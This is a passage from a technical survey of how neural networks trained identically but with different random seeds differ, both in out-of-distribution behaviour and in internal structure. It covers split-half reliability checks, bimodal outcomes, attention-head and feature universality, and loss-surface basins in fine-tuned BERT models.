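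They also pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. ID accuracy stayed within about one point, while accuracy on HANS varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. McCoy and colleagues had guessed that repeating the pretraining would add variation. Across these 100 models, accuracy on one stress test was usually only weakly correlated with accuracy on another. Runs do not seem to differ in a general ability to handle OOD inputs, so a structure that predicts success on subject-object swaps may be unrelated to how well a model handles spelling errors.

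Accuracy can also vary widely between models because the test set is small. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to recognise skin conditions, and accuracy varied more between models on some skin types than on the whole test set. To see whether the size of the groups could explain this, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images many times and recomputed the spread each time. For one skin type with 437 images, the spread was at least as large in 29% of the shuffles as with the real labels. For another with 798 images, this happened in 3% of the shuffles, which is only suggestive because they tested several groups.

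### Checking that the differences are real

Jordan's comparison of scores on two halves of the CIFAR-10 test set is the main reason to be cautious about differences between seeds. The best and worst of his fully trained networks differed by 1.4 points of accuracy, but the networks in the top quarter on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

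This split-half check also estimates the test's reliability. If $r$ is the correlation between the two halves across runs, the reliability of the full test is about $2r/(1+r)$, because the full test is twice as long as each half. For example, a correlation of 0.6 between halves implies a reliability of 0.75.

Jordan also derived an estimate of how much the runs truly differ. Suppose all networks are equally good, but each makes its errors independently, as if tossing a separate biased coin for every image. Let $e_i$ be the share of runs that get example $i$ wrong. Scores on $n$ examples would still vary, by an amount one can calculate, and subtracting it from the observed variance leaves the real part:

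$$\sigma^2_{\text{real}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i)\right)$$

The table gives his results as standard deviations in percentage points. The last column divides the real spread by the observed spread. By Spearman's formula, this ratio is the highest correlation one could expect between any structure and the score, even if the structure were measured perfectly and fully determined how good a network was.

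| Networks and test | Observed spread | Real spread | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the data | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base, paraphrase task | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| BERT-large, paraphrase task | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.93 |

The BERT rows come from 1,000 fine-tunings of each model. With BERT-base, a researcher would need nearly 60 runs to distinguish even a perfect structural explanation from no relationship, and far more for a realistic one. The split-half check uses only scores she already has, and doing it first can keep her from looking for the internal cause of differences that do not exist.

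Even real differences between runs can be uninteresting if they only reflect failed training. Jordan considers fine-tuning BERT-large pathologically unstable, and Dodge and colleagues found that many of their runs on small datasets broke down partway and ended up almost always giving the most common answer. A structure that predicts scores across such runs may only identify the ones in which training failed.

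Jordan's reasoning suggests that independent errors can explain most of the variation among the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues on the ID test, but not on subject-object swaps. The models' rate of agreement implies that independent errors alone could give ID scores a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points, and so a range of about 0.9 points among 100 runs. The observed range was 1.2 points. On subject-object swaps, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of less than four points even on a test of only 100 sentence pairs, but the observed standard deviation was 17 points.

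Jordan found a smaller version of the same contrast among 1,000 ImageNet classifiers. Their real spread in accuracy was 0.034 points on the standard test and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. He does not know why runs differ more on shifted data. Networks that did well on sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet, which is consistent with the weak correlations between stress tests in the BERT models.

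### Certified robustness

The split-half check can itself mislead when it rests on few runs or few examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, applied it to a stricter property than accuracy. A network $f$ is certifiably robust at an image $x$ if a program can prove that no small change to the pixels alters its answer:

$$\max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

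Here $j$ runs over the pixels and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one of them. Le and Cao trained ten networks on handwritten digits and ten others to detect frost in pictures of the Martian surface. They stopped each run once it reached a set accuracy, so by design the runs hardly differed in accuracy. They then tried to certify each network on 100 images, allowing five minutes per image.

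For the digits, at $\epsilon = 0.007$, the networks passed on an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Seeds that did well on the first 50 images also tended to do well on the other 50, with a correlation between 0.97 and 0.99 across three values of $\epsilon$. For the Mars pictures, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on $\epsilon$, and Le and Cao conclude that a seed's advantage there may not carry over to new images.

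The data cannot establish much about the Mars networks. With ten runs, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval of about −0.40 to 0.79. At that value of $\epsilon$, the networks passed on 62% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, only slightly more than the 4.9 points that independent coin tosses with a 62% chance of success would give. Le and Cao doubt that more test images would help, but testing on more images is the obvious next step at the values of $\epsilon$ where the runs differ so little. The digit networks provide stronger evidence, because they show a large and repeatable difference between runs with almost identical accuracy.

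### Image generators

Researchers can test a generative model on as many samples as they choose to generate. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of an image generator and scored each on ten separate sets of 50,000 images. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real photographs, so lower is better. The average score was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between training runs and 0.14 between sets of images from the same model. The runs therefore differed by more than sampling noise alone would explain, though the standard deviation between them was only 1.3% of the average score.

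Varying a single source of randomness gave less spread in FID than varying everything. The spread was 0.22 for data order, 0.29 for initialisation and 0.34 for the random noise that this type of model adds to its training images. When Dufour and colleagues fixed all three, GPU rounding still made the final weights differ by 5% to 6%, but the spread in FID was only 0.05, less than resampling alone produces. In some image classifiers, by contrast, rounding alone produced nearly the full variation. So networks can have clearly different weights and still score alike, and it is worth checking that the chosen source of randomness changes the behaviour of interest.

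Which run was best also depended on how they used the models. After they tuned a setting that controls how closely an image follows its requested category, the new ranking of the 25 runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with the earlier one.

### Outcomes that fall into two clusters

A standard deviation can hide how results are distributed across runs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical. One model, a transformer that had already learned to match images with captions, was fine-tuned on pairs of squiggles and tested on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Four of its five runs got nearly everything right on all three test sets, while the fifth did much worse on each. Runs of a second kind of network,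 trained on the characters, split three to two. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, only the data order varied between the runs.

The main results give the median of five runs, which hides the split. But five runs are too few to establish that there are two clusters, since the one outlying run could come from the long tail of a single distribution. One failure in five is also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 72%.

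In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of runs to study such clusters in connection with a dispute about why a few abilities of large language models seem to appear suddenly at a certain size, while most measures of performance improve smoothly as models grow. Some researchers think the larger models have crossed a threshold of capacity. Others attribute the jumps to scoring, because steady progress on single digits can look like a sudden leap if an answer counts only when every digit is correct. In the paper's latest version, from February 2026, Zhao and colleagues propose that each run tends either to acquire the ability or not, and that size gradually changes the probability that it does.

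They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40, with 200 seeds at each size. The smallest models all failed. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that could not. If $p$ is the share of successful runs, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average scores of successes and failures, then

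$$\text{mean score} = p\,\mu_1 + (1-p)\,\mu_0$$

Beyond that minimum size, $p$ and $\mu_1$ both rose gradually, but the most common outcome jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. Someone who trains one model per size is therefore likely to see a sudden improvement, at a size that depends partly on luck. The curve was smooth for some seeds and abrupt for others. The seed number does not explain this difference, since the initial weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

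To test whether strict scoring created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted symbol of each answer. The clusters remained, so strict scoring did not create them in the addition task, but it could still explain other reported leaps.

Their evidence from larger language models is less direct. They took Qwen2.5, a public family of models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% questions, the version with 500 million parameters (weights) nearly always scored close to zero. With 10%, its scores split into two clusters, and with more than 20%, every run scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. A model three times larger reached that level in every run with only 10%. But the models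 in the lower cluster failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split mostly reflects differences in format rather than knowledge. All the runs also inherited the same pretrained layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much separate pretraining runs would differ.

The experiment closest to the bracket task concerns English questions. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A model might instead move the first auxiliary in the sentence, giving "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on question examples that fit both rules, mixed with other sentences whose structure favours one rule or the other. When 10% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, some of the 80 runs scored near 0% on the OOD test and others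 scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all of those sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

Model size had a different effect here. Larger models applied one rule more consistently, but which rule they applied still varied between runs. When 90% of the sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently, while six-layer models mostly scored 100%, with a few at 0%. The two six-layer clusters are more useful for studying generalisation than those in the addition task, because both contain models that learned a rule that fits the training questions, whereas one group in the addition task failed.

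### Where variation is large

The surveys point to three places to look: training data that fit more than one rule, OOD tests on which those rules disagree, and abilities near the threshold at which a model begins to acquire them. When runs form two tight clusters, the variance between them is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) \approx p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$$

The standard deviation across runs is greatest when half the runs fall into each cluster ($p = 0.5$). If the clusters score 0% and 100%, it is 50 points at $p = 0.5$, 22 at $p = 0.95$ and 10 at $p = 0.99$. A researcher can often move $p$ towards 0.5 by changing the training mixture or model size, as Zhao and colleagues did, and then vary only the seed.

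When models fall into two clear clusters, correlations between structure and behaviour are easy to find but hard to interpret, because models that have learned different rules probably differ in many other ways too. It helps to check whether a structure also predicts the smaller differences within each cluster, provided those differences pass the split-half check. A training configuration chosen because its runs split evenly between the clusters may also be unusual. Larger models might succeed in every run using the same structure, or using a different one that never formed in the models near the threshold.

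## How far identically trained models differ inside

Most interpretability research studies a single trained network. Its findings apply more widely only if retrained copies of that network work the same way. Researchers have tested this assumption on tasks from modular arithmetic to processing English sentences, and how similar the copies appear depends a great deal on how much detail one describes them in.

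### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three influential claims in *Zoom In*. The first is that networks contain meaningful features, such as a pattern of activity that responds to curves in a picture. The second is that interpretable circuits connect these features. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that similar features and circuits appear in different models. In a passage that Trott quotes, they write that if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of special importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

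The hypothesis is most likely to hold for retrained copies, because they differ only in the random seed. A circuit that does not recur in them is unlikely to recur in a model with a different architecture or different training data.

### One task, several algorithms

Early tests used modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A network can add $a$ and $b$ modulo $n$ by treating numbers as angles and giving each candidate answer $c$ the score

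$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k \in K} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency $k$, some wrong answers would score almost as high, so networks combine several frequencies. When $n = 113$, which is prime, all frequencies from 1 to 56 work equally well.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, examined networks trained on this task and on related ones from group theory. Of four seeds at $n = 113$, one used the frequencies 16, 30 and 56, another used 11, 12 and 18, and the other two used four frequencies each. Only the frequency 56 appeared in more than one network. Each network's frequencies accounted for 95% to 98% of the variance in its outputs. A researcher who had studied only the first network could generalise its formula to the other three, but not its frequencies. On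 a harder task, combining the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon, the same account explained only 46% to 68% of the variance across three seeds.

Accurate networks can also use a different formula. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method of adding angles the Clock and describe a second method, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle. If the points lie at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle $(\alpha+\beta)/2$, which is enough to recover the sum. The midpoint's distance from the centre is $|\cos((\alpha-\beta)/2)|$, so when the points are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and the method fails. Networks often run several Pizzas in parallel, probably because two numbers whose points are opposite at one frequency need not be opposite at another. Networks switched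 sharply between the Clock and the Pizza as Zhong and colleagues changed the width and the strength of attention. Width and attention strength are part of the configuration, so the switch does not show that seeds alone produce different algorithms.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes how deep the difference goes. It argues that both methods are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which one can recover a number from its remainders on division by several smaller numbers. Each group of neurons responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer fits all the groups. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a neuron of frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it, because 59/15 is about 3.93. A Clock network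 shows the same pattern, so the two networks narrow down the answer in the same way even though they combine the inputs differently.

The clearest case of seeds producing different algorithms comes from Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Their task is to follow a row of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements and give the order after each one. Most of their models started from a pretrained Pythia with 160 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on series of 100 rearrangements. The models learned one of two methods:

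- The associative method combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. After $l$ layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100.
- The parity method first works out whether the total number of two-object swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the rest of the answer with a version of the associative method.

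Some runs learned the associative method and others the parity method, even when they differed only in data order. Li, Guo and Andreas identified each run's method in two ways. They overwrote parts of the network's activity with activity from another input, and they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current order and its parity from each layer. The two ways always agreed. Only the models that used the parity method had attention heads that picked out the odd rearrangements. These tests rule out some alternatives, such as working through the series one step at a time, but the real computation may be messier than either description.

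The method a run learned also correlated with its OOD behaviour. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to roughly the training length and then dropped steeply, and the associative models usually stayed accurate at greater lengths than the parity models. In the parity models, parity was still correct at lengths where the full answer had already failed. Not all of the paper's runs are evidence for this link between structure and generalisation. To measure how often each method arises, Li, Guo and Andreas varied the architecture, the starting weights and up to 12 data orders, and classified those runs by their generalisation curves after 10,000 steps rather than by their internals. A correlation between method and generalisation in those runs would therefore be true by definition. The counts do show that configuration affects which method a model is likely to learn. Models with the GPT-2 architecture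 split about evenly, whereas Pythia models tended towards the associative method if pretrained and the parity method if not.

### How many heads carry the answer

Language models pretrained on ordinary text also differ internally when only the random seed changes, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. One of their tasks is to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. They wanted to know how many attention heads carry this answer to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction.

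Their tool is the interchange intervention. It needs a base prompt and a donor prompt that differ only in which name is repeated, so that the right answers differ. The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns it on the base prompt while replacing the outputs of a chosen set of heads, $S$, at the last position with their outputs from the donor run. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers the donor's answer. If $\mu_S$ is the share of prompt pairs on which it succeeds, the size of the smallest sufficient set is

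$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold, usually 0.9. Unlike ablation, which shows only that damage to a component hurts, a successful interchange shows that the chosen heads can switch the model to a specific other answer.

He and colleagues applied this to ten runs of Pythia-160m, which has 144 heads, and to two other groups of networks. The recurrent networks read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Each recurrent network has six hidden units, and here $S$ is a set of those units.

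| Networks | Task accuracy | Smallest sufficient set at $\tau = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of Pythia-160m | 91–99% | one head in two runs, two in four, three in three, between three and five in one |
| GPT-2 small | about 99% | three heads |
| Five runs of the GPT-2 small architecture | about 99% | two heads in every run |
| 30 recurrent networks | 100% | two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, four in one |

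The last Pythia run has a range because He and colleagues tested every head individually and all 10,296 pairs, but only some larger sets. The smallest sufficient set they found in that run had five heads.

Counts like these exaggerate some differences, because a head that succeeds on 91% of prompts counts as sufficient and one that succeeds on 89% does not. The success rates themselves don't depend on a cutoff, and they also vary widely between runs. The best single head carries the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one Pythia run and on 23.6% in another. Someone who had studied only the first model would have reported that one head is enough, which is far from true of the second.

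The GPT-2 results are more favourable to universality. The third head in GPT-2 small is weak evidence of variation between seeds, because OpenAI trained that model separately from the other five, which share one recipe. Those five all need exactly two heads. Randomly shuffling the 15 results from the Pythia runs and these five would assign twos to all five about 4% of the time. The amount of variation between seeds therefore probably depends on the configuration, though five runs are too few to be sure that a sixth would also need two heads.

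The number of heads also changes within a run. He and colleagues compared successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two points. In 106 of 161 comparisons, the size of the smallest set changed at one or more of three thresholds. In the run they followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end at step 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set they found grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times.

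If the number of heads fluctuates this much late in training, two runs that differ at the final step might have had the same number a few thousand steps earlier. Researchers who want to correlate circuit size with behaviour should therefore measure circuit size at several late checkpoints of each run and check that it varies more between runs than within them.

Using too few prompts causes a further error. In the GPT-2 models, He and colleagues considered claims of the form "at most $k$ heads suffice" that were false because the best set's success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. The usual procedure estimates the success rate of every candidate set on a batch of prompts. It accepted these false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000, because some of the hundreds of candidates can pass the threshold by luck. The number of interventions needed to settle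 a claim grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

The interchange covers only the last position in the sentence, so the Pythia runs might find the unrepeated name in the same way and differ only in how many heads deliver it. Also, He and colleagues did not test whether one-head and five-head models behave differently on unfamiliar sentences.

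### Matching attention heads between runs

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared attention patterns directly, using small transformers that predict the closing bracket in strings with two kinds of brackets. A programmer would solve this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and some earlier work had found attention patterns that resemble one. Wen and colleagues trained 40 networks from different initialisations and found that most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack. They also measured the sum of squared differences between two networks' attention patterns on the same string. It averaged 2.20, against 2.85 for purely random patterns, even though every network was at least 97% accurate on in-distribution strings.

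They also proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task while spreading its attention evenly over all earlier positions, because its other layers can do the necessary computation. With so many possible solutions, chance largely determines which one a run learns. When they reduced the number of solutions by fixing the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and nesting depth, the average difference between runs fell from 2.20 to 0.24.

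The networks in that experiment had one head per layer. Larger models have many, and a head in one run has no fixed counterpart in the next. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, look for the best match instead. They run 100 prompts through two models and compute the cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns, which is 1 when the patterns are proportional. The stability of head $h$ in one run is its similarity to the most similar head in the same layer of another run, averaged over all the other runs:

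$$\text{stability}(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \max_{j} \; \text{sim}\big(h,\, j_n\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $j_n$ ranges over the heads of that layer in the $n$-th other run. Bali and colleagues trained small language models in 26 configurations, with 50 runs each for two-, four- and eight-layer models and five each for twelve-layer models.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The drop was larger in deeper models and on longer prompts, and it remained when heads could be matched with heads in any layer. But stability is based on a head's best match, and a good match is easier to find where heads resemble each other. Bali and colleagues found that heads are much alike in the early and late layers and most distinctive in the middle. Some of the high stability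 in the early and late layers may therefore only mean that any head there would have been a good match.

Their most practical finding is that switching from the standard optimiser, Adam, to AdamW, which applies weight decay (shrinking the weights) in a separate step, made heads clearly more stable in models of eight and twelve layers. The models' predictive performance barely changed. This gives researchers who study a single model an easy way to make their findings more likely to hold in a retrained copy. It is less useful for comparing seeds, because it may remove the variation that the comparison relies on.

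When a head forms may be more repeatable than where it forms. In Trott's nine seeds at each size of Pythia, previous-token heads tend to appear around step 1,000, but their location varies. In the smallest models, the strongest one was in layer three in some runs and layer four in others, and models of different sizes agreed even less. The curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. This slightly overstates the agreement, since all the curves rise over training. Stronger evidence is that the sharp rise fell between steps 512 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step training run. However, the early checkpoints are spaced by doubling, so differences of a few hundred steps would not show up.

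Trott defined these heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to predictions. Such definitions can mislead, as Rivière and Trott (2025) found in *Start Making Sense(s)*. In the smallest Pythia, they looked for heads that help determine the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". One head gave on average 76% of its attention to the helpful adjective. But the adjective always came directly before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous word would do the same. When they separated the two words, as in "marinated kind of lamb", or used a verb as the clue, the heads they had identified in this model were very sensitive to the change. They repeated the original analysis over training on the model's other seeds, but this cannot distinguish the two explanations if the test sentences fit both.

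### Features that match after a rotation

Runs can also be compared by the information they represent, regardless of which heads or circuits produce it. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total for each position, called the residual stream, and later layers read from this total. The stream at each position is a list of numbers (512 in Pythia-70m), and the individual numbers need not mean anything. If one rotated the space and adjusted all the weights to match, the network would compute the same thing, at least in architectures whose other operations work the same way after the rotation. There is therefore no reason to expect two runs with different initialisations to use the same axes.

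McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether the axes are the only difference. He used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of them active at a time. He trained one on a run of Pythia-70m and applied it to the activity of other runs on the same text. From the third layer on, the reconstruction was worse than simply predicting the average. He then collected the activity of both runs in matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ and computed the rotation $R$ that brings them closest together:

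$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \; \lVert A_2 O - A_1 \rVert$$

After this one rotation, the first run's autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other runs. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations, which fits the idea that each run's axes are set by chance. McCann concludes that independently trained transformers compute the same function in different coordinates.

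The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In his experiments on a small bracket-reading transformer, McCann also gave the autoencoder random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activity. It reconstructed 94% to 98% of the noise's variance, compared with 98% to 99% for rotated activity from other runs. A high score can therefore mean that two runs have similar overall statistics rather than the same features.

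A better test is whether a given feature is active on the same words in both runs. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two runs rose from almost zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, so the runs agree substantially but are far from identical. McCann also reports that most features' directions already match closely between runs before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which would leave matching directions nearly perpendicular. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders all started from the same weights and their directions moved little in training.

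Identically trained models agree less in the components that write to the residual stream than in the stream itself. For the small bracket models, McCann measured the damage from ablating each of ten components in the first run, then used this to predict the damage in four other runs after aligning them as well as he could. Predicted and actual damage had correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it, but they used a different similarity measure for each, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

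Together, these studies support universality at a coarse level of description. Runs of one configuration tend to develop the same kinds of components at about the same time, and their residual streams carry much of the same information after a rotation. They differ much more in which head does a job, how many heads share it and which of several equivalent frequencies they use. Even the algorithm can vary, since a change of data order was enough to switch it in the rearrangement task.

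The structural properties useful for correlating with generalisation are those that can be compared across runs but differ between them, such as the method a run has learned or the success rate of its best head. The surveys of Pythia's heads and features did not test whether such differences matter for OOD behaviour.

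## Loss-surface basins and generalisation in 100 fine-tuned BERT models

A network's position on the loss surface is another structural property that researchers can compare across runs. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured it in the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on natural language inference. Models in the same region tended to take the same shortcuts on out-of-distribution sentences. The study, which Saphra co-authored and which appeared at a conference in 2023, is an early example of the method she later described to Quanta Magazine.

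### Barriers and basins

If a network had only two weights, one could draw its loss surface by plotting each pair of values as a point on a map and the loss as the height above it. Good models would lie in the low parts. BERT has about 110 million weights, so its surface can't be drawn, but researchers can measure the loss along a straight line between two trained models by blending their weights in varying proportions, which is called linear interpolation.

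The height of the barrier on such a line, $\text{BH}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, is the quantity that Kwok and colleagues used: the most by which a blend's loss exceeds the same blend of the two models' own losses. This measure can miss a ridge, because blends sometimes have a lower loss than either of the original models, and a ridge between them may then lie below the level of the endpoints. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, the height of the tallest barrier on any stretch of the line:

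$$\text{CG}(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \sup_{\gamma, \beta \in [0,1]} \text{BH}\big(\gamma\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\theta_2,\; \beta\theta_1 + (1-\beta)\theta_2\big)$$

Here are two invented examples, with the loss measured at five points on each line:

| Share of the second model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
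| Models C and D | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.06 |

Halfway between A and B, the loss is 0.56. The average of the two models' losses, 0.40 and 0.44, is 0.42, so the barrier is 0.14 high. Halfway between C and D, the loss is lower than that of either model, so the barrier height is zero. But between 25% and 75% of the way from C to D, the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.42 and falls again, which gives a convexity gap of 0.06.

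A basin is a region without large bulges. Juneja and colleagues call a region an $\epsilon$-convex basin if, for any sets of weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ in it and any proportions $\alpha_i$ that add up to one,

$$\ell\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i w_i\Big) \le \epsilon + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \ell(w_i)$$

Any two models in such a basin have a convexity gap of at most $\epsilon$. But small gaps between pairs do not guarantee a basin, because the loss can be smooth along the lines joining three models and still have a bump inside the triangle they form.

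### Two groups of models

Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 BERT models, measuring the loss on 512 ID examples at every tenth of the line between the two models. They then applied spectral clustering, which groups models with small gaps between them, and found one group of 88 models and another of 12. Using 256 examples gave the same groups. Earlier work had found that image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained network share a basin, so one might have expected no barriers between the BERT models, which also had a common pretrained starting point.

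The clustering used no OOD data, but the groups differed in accuracy on HANS. When a hypothesis reused the premise's words without following from it, the larger group was right 30.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points. The smaller group averaged 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and its best model got about 16%.

Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller group as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. They call the larger group syntax-aware, partly because of its mistakes. Models in the larger group tend to accept "The artist slept" as following from "If the artist slept, the actor ran", a shortcut that requires recognising "the artist slept" as a clause. Models in the smaller group make this mistake less often, but avoiding it is associated with lower ID accuracy, so they probably don't detect the clause. The labels are relative, since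 even the larger group did worse than guessing on the word-overlap cases. HANS also tests particular shortcuts rather than the use of syntax in general.

Juneja and colleagues measured each model's position between the two groups on a continuous scale. They subtracted its distance to one group's centre from its distance to the other's, using the coordinates that the clustering had assigned. Position had a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy on the word-overlap cases (approximate 95% interval 0.55 to 0.77). Correlations with position are given here without a sign, because the sign depends only on which group comes first. Based on the group averages and standard deviations, group membership alone would give a correlation of about 0.54, so position also carries some information about differences within the groups. Members of the larger group that were near the boundary behaved a little more like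 the bag-of-words models.

### Sharpness as a rival predictor

An older idea is that models in flat parts of the loss surface generalise better than models in sharp, narrow ones. If OOD data shift the surface slightly, a model on a flat floor should still have a low loss, while a model in a narrow ravine may end up on its wall. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss that a tiny change to the weights can cause:

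$$\text{sharpness}(\theta) = 100 \times \frac{\max_{\theta'} \ell(\theta') - \ell(\theta)}{1 + \ell(\theta)}, \qquad |\theta'_i - \theta_i| \le 10^{-5}\,(|\theta_i| + 1)$$

Its correlation with accuracy on the word-overlap cases had a magnitude of only 0.24, so it accounted for 6% of the variance, compared with 45% for position.

A known weakness of this definition is that one can often change the sharpness without changing the network's outputs, by multiplying the weights in one layer and dividing those in the next by the same number. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) used a measure that avoids this by scaling the allowed change to each weight by the weight's size. When applied to 50 of the same 100 models, the measure had a rank correlation with error no higher than 0.04 on the ID test and on three parts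 of HANS, so sharper models did not tend to have higher error.

They also studied 72 image models pretrained to match pictures with captions, most of which were then fine-tuned with varying settings. The flatter models did worse on several out-of-distribution tests. The learning rate probably explains this, since higher rates gave flatter models but also changed more of what the models had learned in pretraining. Pooling configurations can cause this kind of confounding, which the 100 BERT models avoid because they share one configuration.

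### Paraphrases and grammatical judgements

Juneja and colleagues repeated the study with 100 new BERT models that they fine-tuned to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Their OOD test, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs with the same words in a different order, like "How do I fly from Oslo to Rome?" and "How do I fly from Rome to Oslo?" The models again formed two groups, and a model's position had a correlation of 0.64 with its OOD score. But the groups' average scores were 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference in behaviour was small. The result supports a link between basins and generalisation but doesn't show that the two groups learned very different rules.

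A third task, judging whether English sentences are grammatical, provides weaker evidence. One of the 48 models accounted for all the large convexity gaps, and it had the best OOD score. A model picked at random would have the best score about 2% of the time. One model is too few to show what the models in a basin have in common. Juneja and colleagues also chose the training program for this task because it produced more pronounced barriers.

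### When the final rule becomes predictable

To check whether the smaller group only needed more training to join the larger one, Juneja and colleagues compared the paraphrase models at steps 15,000, 25,000 and 34,110, the end of fine-tuning. Some models in the smaller group near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but models close to the centre of either group moved even closer to that centre. More training of the same kind would therefore probably not have merged the groups.

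They suggest that measurements early in training could predict a model's final rule. This would not require test data, because position calculated from the training loss had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on the word-overlap cases of HANS. However, their earliest checkpoint was 44% of the way through fine-tuning, and they did not try to forecast the behaviour of new runs. A forecast would also need other runs for comparison, since the convexity gap is a property of a pair of models.

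### In-distribution accuracy and plain distance

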